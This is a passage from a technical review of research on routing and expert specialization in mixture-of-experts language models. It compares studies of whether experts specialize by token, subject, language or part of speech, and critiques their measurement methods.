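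They also followed tokens through several layers. In layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, they grouped tokens whose top experts matched in every layer. One group contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and a Chinese term for fats in the blood. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked the type of a variable in Python code.

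With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so tokens that share one are likely to be alike in some way. Comparing these groups with other groupings is therefore more informative. The researchers sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer using control, content or the whole hidden state, and grouped tokens that stayed together in all nine layers. An automated check rated at least 95 percent of the groups as interpretable in all three cases, so control was not clearly better by this measure. But in samples of ten tokens, groups based on content contained on average only 1.1 different tokens, so they mostly repeated a single word. Groups based on the whole hidden state contained 1.4, and groups based on control 4.3. Control seems to group different words by related meanings or roles, which is simpler information than the whole hidden state contains.

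Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, show that routing can already be partly explained. They used the features of a sparse autoencoder to predict which experts gpt-oss-20b would route tokens to, and reached an F1 score of 0.73. F1 combines the share of predicted choices that were right with the share of actual choices that were predicted, and its maximum is 1. They also turned the most useful features into written descriptions of each expert. A language model using these descriptions predicted routing with an F1 score of 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on the tokens each expert receives. The method needs a good sparse autoencoder, so it still depends on progress in interpreting hidden states, but it does not require a complete account of them.

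The pessimistic inference is more plausible for what experts compute than for how the router chooses them. An expert processes the whole hidden state, including content that did not affect the router's choice, so even a complete account of why a token reached an expert would not explain what the expert does with it.

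## Whether experts receive particular words or particular subjects

Researchers can see which tokens an expert receives by running a trained model on text and recording the router's choices. This record shows whether the router separates law from biology, nouns from verbs, or just one word from another, but not what the expert does with its tokens. Studies since 2022 have used different models and measures and reached different answers. Texts on different subjects also use different words, which makes it hard to tell whether a router responds to the subject or the words.

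### Experts for commas, articles and names

*ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) followed tokens through an encoder–decoder model with 4.1 billion parameters. In this older kind of transformer, an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. Each had six MoE layers with 32 experts per layer. The encoder read text in which marker tokens replaced some stretches of words, and the decoder had to supply the missing words.

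Some encoder experts had obvious specialties. One mostly received punctuation, another "the", another verbs such as "died" and "fell", and another proper names. In every layer, at least one expert specialized in the marker tokens. Zoph and colleagues selected these examples, and many other experts had no clear specialty, so the examples don't show how common specialized experts are. In *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022), Fedus, Dean and Zoph call specialization in articles such as "the" shallow.

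The decoder experts had no meaningful specialties. To compare them with the encoder experts, the researchers calculated the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of marker tokens that go to expert i. An even split among n experts has an entropy of ln n. In the encoder, the entropy fell from 2.2 in the first MoE layer, equivalent to an even split among about nine experts, to 1.2 in the last, equivalent to about three. In the decoder it was 3.4 in every layer, equivalent to an even split among about 30 of the 32 experts.

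A version trained on many languages had encoder experts for numbers and for prepositions, and the same expert received both "for" and the French "pour". No expert specialized in a language. Zoph and colleagues attributed this to load balancing, because the router had to balance each group of two to four texts, which covered only a few languages. Qiu and colleagues later measured this small-batch problem. When Zoph and colleagues tried balancing over more text in 2022, they usually got worse balance and a worse model, so they left the problem open.

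Some researchers replaced the learned router with a fixed random rule that assigns each word to an expert, and their models were competitive with models with learned routers. A learned router may therefore gain little from anything in the hidden state beyond the word itself.

### Little difference between subjects in Mixtral

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, looked for experts that specialize in subjects such as mathematics, biology and philosophy. Their model, Mixtral, has 32 layers, and each layer has eight experts and runs two of them per token. They gave it documents from different parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and counted how many tokens each expert received in the first, sixteenth and last layers.

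In all three layers, the counts were very similar for scientific papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems differed slightly. Particular words showed clearer patterns. "Self" in Python code and "Question" in English often went through the same expert, and the tokens that indent code always went to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues concluded that routing follows syntax more than subject.

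They also measured how often two neighboring tokens went to the same expert. The table gives the range across eight parts of the Pile.

| Layer | Same first choice | At least one expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13.6–14.9% | 44.9–49.9% |
| Sixteenth | 23.6–28.4% | 61.6–67.0% |
| Last | 19.7–26.3% | 44.5–53.6% |
| Expected by chance | 12.5% | 46% |

These figures complicate the conclusion about syntax. Neighboring tokens are rarely the same word, so if routing depended only on the word, neighbors would go to the same expert about as often as chance predicts. They did in the first layer, but in the sixteenth, neighbors had the same first-choice expert about twice as often. Something that neighbors share, such as the sentence they belong to, must affect routing there. Uneven use of the experts would also raise these rates, but probably only a little, because Mixtral used its experts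 fairly evenly.

### The same word, the same experts

The strongest evidence for routing by word comes from *OpenMoE*, by Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024). Their most fully trained model had 8.7 billion parameters and 24 layers, four of them MoE layers with 32 experts each. They mostly examined the third MoE layer, because the others looked similar.

Like Mixtral, the model used nearly all its experts about equally for books, code, encyclopedia articles and other kinds of text. Its use of experts also varied little among four programming languages, but it varied more among natural languages. In translations of TED talks into 12 languages, the model strongly favored experts 5 and 16 for both simplified and traditional Chinese, and favored expert 14 for Japanese and Korean.

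Xue and colleagues then followed individual tokens. The tokens "ed" and "an" each went to the same few experts almost regardless of context, even though "ed" ends many different words and "an" can be an article or the start of "another". Experts also received groups of similar tokens: "can", "will" and "would" were among those most often sent to expert 31, and "have", "has" and "had" among those most often sent to expert 30. The researchers called this context-independent specialization. It would explain the result for languages too, since different languages mostly use different tokens.

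Routing also settled early. Copies of the model saved at different points in training sent "ed" and "an" to almost exactly the same experts, even though the share of code in the training data had fallen from 52 to 20 percent and the training objective had changed between those points. Xue and colleagues suggest that once an expert has learned to handle a token, sending that token to another expert increases the error, so training restores the original routing. They suspect that routing was fixed during the warm-up phase at the start of training. But they kept a copy only every 200 billion tokens, out of 1.1 trillion, so their evidence shows only that routing settled within roughly the first fifth of training.

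*OLMoE* (Muennighoff et al.) compared which 8 of a layer's 64 experts the model chose for each token at several points during training with its choices at the end. After 1 percent of training, up to about 60 percent of the choices already matched the final ones, compared with 12.5 percent for random routing. After 40 percent of training, up to about 80 percent matched. Routing settled most slowly in the first layer. Because the test used the same text each time, it shows that routing settles early but not that it ignores context.

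### Parts of speech

A router that groups "can" with "will" might be sorting tokens by grammar. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024) tested this on six models, using 5,000 English sentences with each word labeled as a noun, verb, adjective or other part of speech.

For each part of speech in each layer, they found the experts that received the most tokens, counting only as many experts as the model runs per token. They calculated what share of that part of speech's tokens went to those experts and averaged the results. The "ratio" column below is the actual share divided by the share under an even split. They also trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech from the list of experts it passed through.

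| Model | Experts per token | Share to busiest experts | Even split | Ratio | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 2.1 | 86% |
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 2.0 | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 3.9 | 89% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 4.6 | 80% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 5.8 | 82% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 3.9 | 75% |

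Which model looks most specialized depends on the measure. DBRX has the highest share, Qwen1.5-MoE has the highest ratio of share to even split, and Phi-3.5-MoE has the most predictable parts of speech. OLMoE ranks first if we subtract the even split from the share instead of dividing by it, although its parts of speech were the hardest to predict.

Each measure has a flaw. The first would exceed the even split even if routing ignored grammar, because some experts receive more tokens of every kind. To avoid this, Antoine and colleagues also compared each expert's mix of parts of speech with that of the whole collection. The average KL divergence between the two ranged from 0.21 in DBRX to 0.73 in Qwen1.5-MoE, so experts do receive different mixes. The prediction test represented each chosen expert by its number, as if expert 7 were more like expert 8 than like expert 60. This probably makes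 prediction harder for models with many experts, and the three models with 60 or more had the lowest accuracy.

More seriously, this study cannot separate the effect of grammar on routing from the effect of particular words. Guessing each word's most common part of speech was right 91 percent of the time, more often than predictions from any model's routing. The researchers also split the data by token, so the same word could appear in both the training and the test data. A network predicting part of speech from routing could therefore do well by learning which experts usually receive "the" and that "the" is an article. Testing it on words it had not seen in training would show whether the routing contains any information about grammar beyond the identity of the word.

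### Clear differences between subjects

Muennighoff and colleagues measured specialization by subject as the share of a domain's tokens for which an expert is among those chosen. OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts per token, so an even split would give each expert a share of 12.5 percent. Many experts' shares were far above or below this for particular kinds of text, and one expert in the first layer received nearly every token of arXiv papers. The shares were much more even for general web text, which mixes many subjects. The researchers also tested Mixtral and found shares close to an even split for every kind of text, as Jiang and colleagues had.

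An expert is a specialist only if the share of tokens it receives differs between kinds of text, as it did for many of OLMoE's experts. An expert that received every token of every text would have a share of 100 percent for arXiv, but it would not be a specialist, because its share would be the same for everything else.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also found that the use of experts differed between domains, in two test models of about 16 billion parameters rather than in DeepSeek-V3 itself. One model was trained with a loss that balanced the use of experts within each text, and the other with the bias method, which balanced it over whole batches. On three parts of the Pile, the second model's use of experts varied more between domains in all layers.

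Like Qiu and colleagues, DeepSeek attributes the difference to balancing over more text. To test whether this also explained the second method's better performance, the company trained smaller models with a loss calculated over whole batches. At 1 billion parameters, the prediction error was 2.258 with the loss for each text and 2.253 with either the batch loss or the second method. At 3 billion, the corresponding errors were 2.085 and 2.080. These results support DeepSeek's explanation for the better performance. However, its comparison of domains changed both the balancing method and the amount of text covered. Qiu and colleagues varied only the amount of text, so their experiments are better evidence that the amount affects specialization.

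### Subjects have their own vocabulary

None of these measurements shows that a router selects experts by subject. Suppose a router sends every equals sign, and nothing else, to expert A. If equals signs make up 5 percent of the tokens in computer code and 0.05 percent of those in novels, expert A receives a share of the code 100 times as large as its share of the novels. It looks like a specialist in code, even though it also receives every equals sign that appears in a novel.

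In OpenMoE, expert 21 received slightly more code and mathematics, and its top tokens included "=" and the line break, which are common in both. Similarly, in one of OLMoE's middle layers, arXiv papers and code were often routed to the same experts, one of which mostly received terms of measurement such as "sq" and "GHz". Another expert, which received many tokens from books, received words for family members, such as "grandmother" and "husband". Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that domain specialization and vocabulary specialization are closely linked.

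The words that an expert receives can also share a subject. When the researchers counted only the highest-scoring expert for each word, another OLMoE expert in the same layer received "Jesus" 98 percent of the time, "pray" 81 percent and "Quran" 80 percent, compared with 1.6 percent under an even split. Other experts favored place names and days of the week. An expert for religious words seems sensitive to subject in some sense. If it responded to religion as a subject, though, it should also receive an ordinary word such as "book" more often in a sermon than in a cookbook, which counts of whole documents cannot show.

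Experiments can separate words from their meaning by putting the same word in different contexts or by expressing the same meaning in different words, for example through translation.

### Why Mixtral looks different

Xue and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick all give upcycling as the likely reason that Mixtral, unlike OLMoE, showed so little specialization by subject. In upcycling, developers copy the feed-forward layers of a trained dense model to make the experts, then continue training. Mixtral's experts were probably copies of those layers in Mistral 7B, a dense model from the same company. Identical experts process every token equally well, so at first it makes no difference which one the router chooses, and further training may not make them very different.

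This is plausible, and Xue and colleagues found some support for it. DeepSeekMoE, which was trained from scratch, routed each token to the same experts about as consistently as OpenMoE did, while Mixtral did not. But these models also differ in other ways. For example, Mixtral has only eight experts per layer.

Having few experts can hide specialization. One expert might receive 20 percent of the tokens in code and 5 percent of those in fiction, while another receives 5 percent of the code and 20 percent of the fiction. If one larger expert replaced both, it would receive 25 percent of each and show no preference. Each expert in a layer of eight has to handle far more kinds of token than each expert in a layer of 64.

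*ReMoE* (2024) tested a small ordinary MoE model with eight experts per layer and also found that most experts received roughly equal shares of six kinds of text. If that model was trained from scratch, as is usual for such comparisons, an even distribution can occur without upcycling. But specialization is still possible with eight experts. The study's own design, which lets the number of selected experts vary, also had eight. In its sixth layer, more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange went to a single expert, a far larger share than from other sources.

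Lasy and colleagues (2026) also report nearly proportional routing across parts of the Pile in much newer models, so this result is not unique to Mixtral. None of these comparisons changes only the starting weights, so upcycling remains a reasonable guess at the cause. Upcycling does not seem to have made Mixtral's routing uninformative, because a token's part of speech could be predicted better from the experts it passed through in Mixtral than in OLMoE.

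### The same word in different contexts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested whether context affects routing by placing the word "apple" in an everyday context and in one about programming. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the two uses of "apple" went to mostly the same experts, but they shared fewer experts in later layers. The researchers found a similar pattern for a six-token sentence placed in an everyday context and in a medical one.

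A linear router should behave this way, because the two uses of "apple" start with nearly the same hidden state, and attention to the different surrounding words then moves their hidden states apart.

One word and one sentence are enough to show that context can affect routing in this model, but not how large the effect usually is. They also don't contradict everything in *OpenMoE*, since a word can keep some of its experts while others change. Xue and colleagues illustrated their finding mainly with short, common tokens such as "ed" and "an". Context may affect these less than a word like "apple", which can be a fruit or a company.

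Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick believe that OpenMoE's routing did not depend on context because the model had not trained for long enough. No one has tested this directly, and some evidence counts against it. DeepSeekMoE showed the same pattern. In OpenMoE, the routing of the tokens examined hardly changed between copies of the model saved during training, though it should have changed visibly if more training made routing depend on context. OLMoE trained on 5 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as OpenMoE, and some of its experts still received particular words almost every time. A better test would compare the same word in different contexts at several points in the training of one model.

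OLMoE also suggests one way routing can depend on both words and context. In its later layers, a token's experts depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the one it had just read. The prediction depends on all the preceding text, so the same input word can go to different experts when different words are likely to follow. Counting only input words would then make routing look less tied to vocabulary than it is.

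### Words with two meanings

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, ran larger tests of whether routing depends on meaning. They used six models, from DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 16 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1 with about 670 billion. The first test used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, as "carry" does in carrying camping gear and in sound that carries over water.

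They measured how many experts the two uses had in common, corrected for chance:

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Here o is the number of experts that two uses of a word share, k is the number chosen per token and N is the number in the layer. Two random choices share k²/N experts on average. DeepSeek-R1 chooses 8 of 256, so that average is 0.25. If two uses of a word share six experts, the score is 5.75/7.75, or 0.74. A score of 1 means the two uses share all their experts, and 0 means they share no more than expected by chance.

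In all six models, the overlap in experts was significantly higher when the word had the same sense. The second test kept the sentence the same and replaced one word. For example, "My last show was glorious" became "My last show was splendid", which means nearly the same, or "My last show was notable", which doesn't. Again, all six models used more of the same experts for the original word and its replacement when their meanings were similar. The difference was usually largest in the middle layers and tended to be larger in bigger models.

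This is good evidence that the word alone doesn't determine routing, but the effect is small. Averaged over the layers, the scores for same and different meanings differed by at most about 0.06. Two uses of the same word usually shared many experts whether or not the sense matched, so the word still mattered much more than its sense.

The tests also cannot show that the router responds to meaning itself. Different senses of a word usually appear with different surrounding words, and attention adds information about those words to the hidden state, so the router could be responding to them. The prompts also ended just where the model had to define the word. If routing partly reflects the text the model is about to write, as in OLMoE, different senses would be routed differently because their definitions differ.

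### Different languages, shared experts

Translation is a stronger test, because two languages can express the same content with almost no words in common. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE routed English passages and their translations into 12 languages.

For each passage and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over all tokens, which gives the overall weight of each expert. They then compared the weights q for English with the weights r for the translation, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

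JS = ½ Σ q ln(q/m) + ½ Σ r ln(r/m)

Here m is the average of q and r, and the sums run over the experts. The divergence is zero if both versions use the experts in the same proportions. The researchers also adjusted the divergence because routers tend to concentrate their probability on fewer experts in later layers.

Translations used quite different experts from their English originals in the first and last layers, but much more similar ones in the middle layers. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In Phi-3.5-MoE, it appeared only after the first two layers. OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, showed it clearly only for languages it could partly handle, such as French and Chinese.

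This would be hard to explain if routing in the middle layers depended only on words. It also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about languages. Zoph and colleagues' router could not separate languages without disrupting the balance within small groups of texts. OpenMoE's router mostly followed individual tokens, so it could hardly avoid separating them. In the newer models, whether routing separates languages depends on the layer.

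Similar routing for a passage and its translation does not by itself show that the middle layers respond to meaning. If these layers used their experts in much the same way for any ordinary text, an unrelated passage would match the original too. Comparing each translation with a different English passage would test this. Some indirect evidence suggests that the middle layers do not treat all text alike. When Bandarkar and colleagues compared medical and mathematical texts in English with general ones, routing differed most in the middle layers. These differences were smaller than those between languages, though, and medical and mathematical texts also have their own vocabulary.

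The models understood a language better when their middle layers routed it more like English. The correlation there between routing difference and accuracy on questions about the same passages was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE, and weaker in gpt-oss-20b, between −0.40 and −0.60. Routing for Bambara, a West African language that the models could barely read, was very different from routing for English in every layer. Such correlations could arise because models have trained more on some languages, which would both improve understanding and bring routing closer to that of English.

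### Sending foreign questions to English experts

Bandarkar and colleagues tested whether routing affects performance by changing it. They first looked for specialized experts by taking the share of tokens for which the router chose each expert in mathematical or medical English text and subtracting the corresponding share in general English text. They did the same for text in other languages. With a threshold of 30 percentage points, no expert in any of the four models specialized in both one of the two subjects and a language other than English.

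They then asked three of the models mathematics questions in ten other languages. For every token, they raised the scores of the middle-layer experts that specialized in English mathematics, or forced the router to choose those experts. The table gives the average accuracy across the ten languages.

| Model | Experts favored | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4% | 78.0% |
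| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5% | 58.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 68.9% | 71.5% |

On medical questions, favoring the experts for medicine raised average scores by 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points. The overall gains were statistically significant, but results for individual languages varied. Swahili scores on mathematics rose from 52.4 to 62.0 percent in gpt-oss-20b, while Thai scores fell from 84.8 to 80.4 percent in Qwen3. The paper is inconsistent about Bengali. Its opening diagram shows a rise from 77.6 to 82.4 percent, but its detailed results for Qwen3 show a rise from 77.6 to only 79.6 percent. With 250 questions, those are gains of 12 and 5 correct answers.

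The researchers chose the threshold and the strength of the change separately for each model. If they used the same questions to choose these settings and to measure the small gains, they could have exaggerated them. The choice of layers mattered more than these settings, because extending the change slightly beyond the middle layers lowered performance substantially. At least some middle-layer experts that specialize in English mathematics therefore seem to help with mathematics in other languages too. This is better evidence of a shared function than token counts, although the test does not show what any of these experts computes.

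## What individual experts and their neurons compute

Three studies from 2026 look beyond the tokens that experts receive, and they disagree about whether an expert has a single function. Herbst and colleagues conclude that each expert has a narrow task, such as closing brackets in mathematical formulas, while Lasy and colleagues conclude that an expert responds to several unrelated features. Zhou and colleagues, as noted earlier, find that the neurons that matter for a domain are spread over many experts. None of the studies finds that experts generally specialize in broad subjects.

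### Detecting a concept with a few neurons

Herbst and colleagues first asked whether neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. They used k-sparse probing, which tests whether k neurons are enough to detect a concept:

1. Collect tokens that are examples of the concept, such as exponents in formulas, and tokens that are not.
2. Calculate each neuron's average activation on the examples and on the other tokens.
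3. Keep the k neurons for which these two averages differ most.
4. Train a simple linear classifier to detect the concept from those k activations alone, and test it on new tokens.

The score is again F1, or 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of "yes" answers that are right and R is the share of the concept's examples that are found. A high score with k = 1 means a single neuron detects the concept well. If the score is low at k = 1 and rises with k, the information is spread over several neurons. Even a perfect score doesn't prove a neuron has only one role, because the neuron might also respond to something rare in the sample.

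The study covered six MoE models, six dense models and 58 concepts. Sixteen of the concepts were parts of speech, 12 came from LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), 20 from computer code, and 10 were properties such as being written in capitals. For each concept, the researchers tested every layer of a dense model and every expert of an MoE model, and reported the best result.

The MoE models did better in all four categories. The gap was largest with one neuron, where experts often had nearly perfect scores. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion. Since the two models have about the same total number of parameters, Herbst and colleagues infer that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic. Among the MoE models, those that run a smaller share of their experts tended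 to score higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs one expert in 16, did better than Mixtral, which runs one in four.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) had found a similar effect in toy models. Its MoE models had less superposition than dense models with the same number of either active or total parameters.

One reason to expect this is that a neuron in an expert only has to be unambiguous among the tokens the router sends to that expert. If no French text reaches the expert, it doesn't matter how the neuron would respond to French.

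### Why the test favors experts

Comparing models by their best result favors the one with more candidates. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, while OLMo-7B has 32 layers. OLMoE also has about 1.05 million expert neurons, compared with about 350,000 feed-forward neurons in OLMo-7B, so its best neuron would probably be better even if its average neuron were not.

Small samples make this problem worse. Each concept started with 5,000 tokens, but the researchers tested an expert only on the tokens the router sent it. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 312 of the 5,000, and the test would use a quarter of those, or 78. If all 6,144 experts could detect a concept with 80 percent accuracy, the best score on 78 tokens each would be about 95 percent by luck alone. Choosing the best expert on separate data would have removed this advantage, but the paper describes no such data. Mixtral has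 only 256 experts, and each receives about four times as many of the tokens, so luck raises its best score less. This difference could explain part of the apparent benefit of sparser routing.

The router can also raise a classifier's F1 score by sending an expert mostly examples of the concept. Half of the 5,000 tokens were examples, but the tokens that reach a given expert may not be evenly split. If an expert receives 1,000 examples and 100 other tokens, a classifier that labels every token as an example gets an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on the balanced sample. The paper doesn't mention restoring the balance after routing.

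Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter. Studying neurons on the tokens they process is reasonable, but the score then reflects both the router and the neuron. A fairer comparison would balance each expert's tokens, choose the expert on separate data and give both models the same number of candidate neurons. The toy models make some real effect likely, but its size in large models is uncertain.

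### Labels for whole experts

Even if every neuron in an expert had one clear role, the expert could still be a collection of a thousand unrelated detectors. Herbst and colleagues therefore tested whether a short label can describe a whole expert:

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens, in passages of 32. For each token that an expert processes, measure the length of the vector it adds to the hidden state, which is its output multiplied by its router weight.
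2. Keep the 40 passages that contain the expert's largest contributions.
3. Show a language model 20 of these passages, together with the three next tokens that the expert's output favors most at each peak. Ask for a label of 3 to 12 words.
4. Give a second language model the label, 10 of the remaining passages and 10 passages in which other experts were active. Ask which passages fit the label.

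The researchers find the favored tokens in step 3 by multiplying the expert's output by the unembedding matrix, which the model normally uses to turn its final hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

Every expert was labeled in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for a baseline that accepts every passage. But an average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, and the 40 passages show only its strongest responses, so the rest could be quite different.

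The researchers then wrote 20 new sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts. They used each expert's label to predict that it would be active at one word in the sentence and raise the score of another. For example, one sentence for an expert labeled as handling Asian and African names mentioned heavy traffic in Dhaka, Bangladesh. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word's score.

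This evidence is weaker than it seems because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any chosen expert that raises the word's score at all is among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 percent of the time, while random routing would leave it out 87.5 percent of the time. The test still suggests that labels help predict when an expert is active. It doesn't show that the expert is necessary for predicting the word, because the researchers did not remove any experts.

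### Closing brackets and naming spells

The table describes three OLMoE experts. The last two columns show how unusual the tokens that an expert receives ("input") and the next tokens that it promotes ("output") are for its layer. Herbst and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's use of the clusters and the layer's average. The scale runs from 0, when the expert matches the average, to 1, when they have no clusters in common.

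| Expert | Label, in short | F1 of label | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closing LaTeX brackets | 1.00 | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Role-playing games | 0.82 | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Asian and African names | 0.88 | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The first expert receives many kinds of symbols and commands inside formulas, but it mostly favors closing brackets. The second mainly receives common words such as "and" and "into" in texts about games, but it favors words such as "raid", "spell" and "dungeon". Counting only the words these experts receive would miss most of what distinguishes them.

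The third expert shows that a label can score well and still be misleading. The expert seems to respond to letter sequences such as "iy" and "aw" and to favor similar fragments. Such fragments are common in the names the label mentions, but the expert appears to detect spelling rather than geography.

Herbst and colleagues also use the output scores to argue that late experts perform tasks and do not represent broad subjects. Across OLMoE's late layers, the scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. However, splitting clusters into smaller ones can never lower the divergence these scores measure, so a broad specialist's score should also rise. The study's clusters were not exact subdivisions of each other, but the same tendency applies. The role-playing expert's score rose from 0.106 to 0.417, although role-playing games are a subject. The scores show that some experts favor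 a narrow set of words, but not whether those words belong to a task or to a small subject.

The labels suggest a mixture of specializations. One OLMoE expert, which the researchers describe as close to a domain expert, works mostly on legal and patent documents. Another helps complete the names of chemicals, and a Qwen3 expert responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

### Unrelated features in one expert

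Lasy and colleagues start from a counting argument. Text contains far more narrow categories, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, than a layer has experts. Each expert must therefore handle several of these categories, which they call micro-domains. They compare two hypotheses:

- **Domain specialization:** An expert's micro-domains are similar and together form a recognizable subject, such as medicine.
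- **Superposed specialization:** An expert's micro-domains are largely unrelated.

One argument for superposed specialization is that it reduces interference between features. If two features rarely occur together, an expert can use the same neurons for both with little risk of confusion. Features of the same subject occur together more often, so sending them to different experts is safer. This extends the usual explanation of polysemantic neurons to whole experts. But related inputs may need similar processing, which would be a reason to keep them together. The argument doesn't show which effect is stronger.

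The second argument is that load balancing over small batches spreads each subject over all the experts, an effect Qiu and colleagues measured. Each expert therefore receives a mix of subjects, such as medicine and law. If this is why each expert's features are varied, experts in models balanced over large, varied batches should have less varied features, but Lasy and colleagues did not test this.

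### Counting the clusters

To test the hypotheses, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predict when the router will choose each expert. A language model described each feature in words, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 of its features would ideally fall into one cluster. If its features were random, they would occupy about

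50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters, assuming that all clusters are equally large. The actual average was 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

These averages are clearly inconsistent with one cluster per expert, but that is a demanding standard, since a medical expert could easily have features in separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and hospitals. Random features would occupy 16.6 clusters only if the clusters were equal in size, and fewer otherwise, so the experts may be closer to random than a comparison with 16.6 would imply.

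The count also doesn't show how the features are distributed. An expert with ten features in one cluster and ten others each in a different cluster would occupy 11 clusters, about the average. So would an expert with about two features in each of 11 clusters, but only the first expert has a main subject. The share of features in the largest cluster would help to tell them apart.

Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral analysis by Jiang and colleagues on gpt-oss-20b, with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and source, they calculated

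share of the expert's tokens from the source / share of all tokens from the source

A law expert, for example, would have a ratio far above 1 for legal text. Most ratios were close to 1, although some experts strongly favored computer code or scientific papers. These results are evidence against a general division of experts by source, but they don't rule out specialization in subjects that appear across several sources.

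### Testing labels on typical tokens

Lasy and colleagues built a method called RouterInterp on this idea. It uses 45 features to describe an expert instead of looking for one theme. For each feature, a language model compares passages in which the router chose the expert with passages in which the feature was present but the router chose other experts. The language model then writes a single description that keeps unrelated uses separate.

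A second language model used each description to judge 15 passages containing tokens the expert had processed and 85 containing none. The table gives the average F1.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp description | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Description by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |

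Accepting every passage would give a score of 0.26. On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp scored about 65 percent higher than the token lists. Lasy and colleagues gave this figure as 57 percent in an earlier version of their abstract.

The scores of 0.305 and 0.383 are compatible with the scores above 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, because the tests differed. Their test had equal numbers of matching and non-matching passages, and the matching ones came from the expert's strongest responses. The new test used any passage containing tokens the expert had processed, and its judge applied a stricter standard. In OLMoE, 19 percent of the descriptions from the older method were so narrow that they scored zero. A short label can therefore describe an expert's strongest responses well but miss most of the tokens it processes.

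RouterInterp probably benefits from writing longer descriptions. Increasing the number of features from 25 to 45 made descriptions about 90 tokens longer and raised the score by about 0.03. Sorting passages by feature also helps. When a language model wrote descriptions from whole passages without sorting them, the judge accepted too many passages. When descriptions were written from pairs of neighboring tokens, the judge missed too many. Sorting by feature reduced both problems, but on gpt-oss-20b the judge was still wrong about more than half of the passages it accepted.

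### Neurons that matter for a domain

Zhou and colleagues measured the importance of single neurons inside the experts. The importance of neuron i in expert e for a collection of text is

I = √(Σ [p(t) a(t)]²) × ‖w‖

Here p(t) is the router's weight for the expert on token t, or zero if the token isn't routed to that expert, a(t) is the neuron's activation, and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the expert's output when its activation is 1. For example, if a neuron with ‖w‖ = 3 has activations of 2 and 1 on two tokens, and the router weights are 0.5 and 0.2, its importance is 3 × √((0.5 × 2)² + (0.2 × 1)²), or about 3.06. A neuron can therefore be important because its activations are large, because its expert is used often, or because ‖w‖ is large.

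They applied this to six MoE models and nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of ordinary text and one of multiple-choice questions, and the ninth group was code. For each group, they selected the most important 6.25 percent of neurons in every layer.

Two separate samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 percent of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different groups shared 15 to 24 percent, compared with 6.25 percent by chance. The sets of neurons therefore depend on the kind of text, but not only on its subject. When the researchers compared ordinary text with multiple-choice questions on the same subject, the overlap averaged 35 percent across four set sizes, compared with 61 to 67 percent within a single group. Much of the apparent domain specialization therefore reflects the format of the text or the datasets it came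 from.

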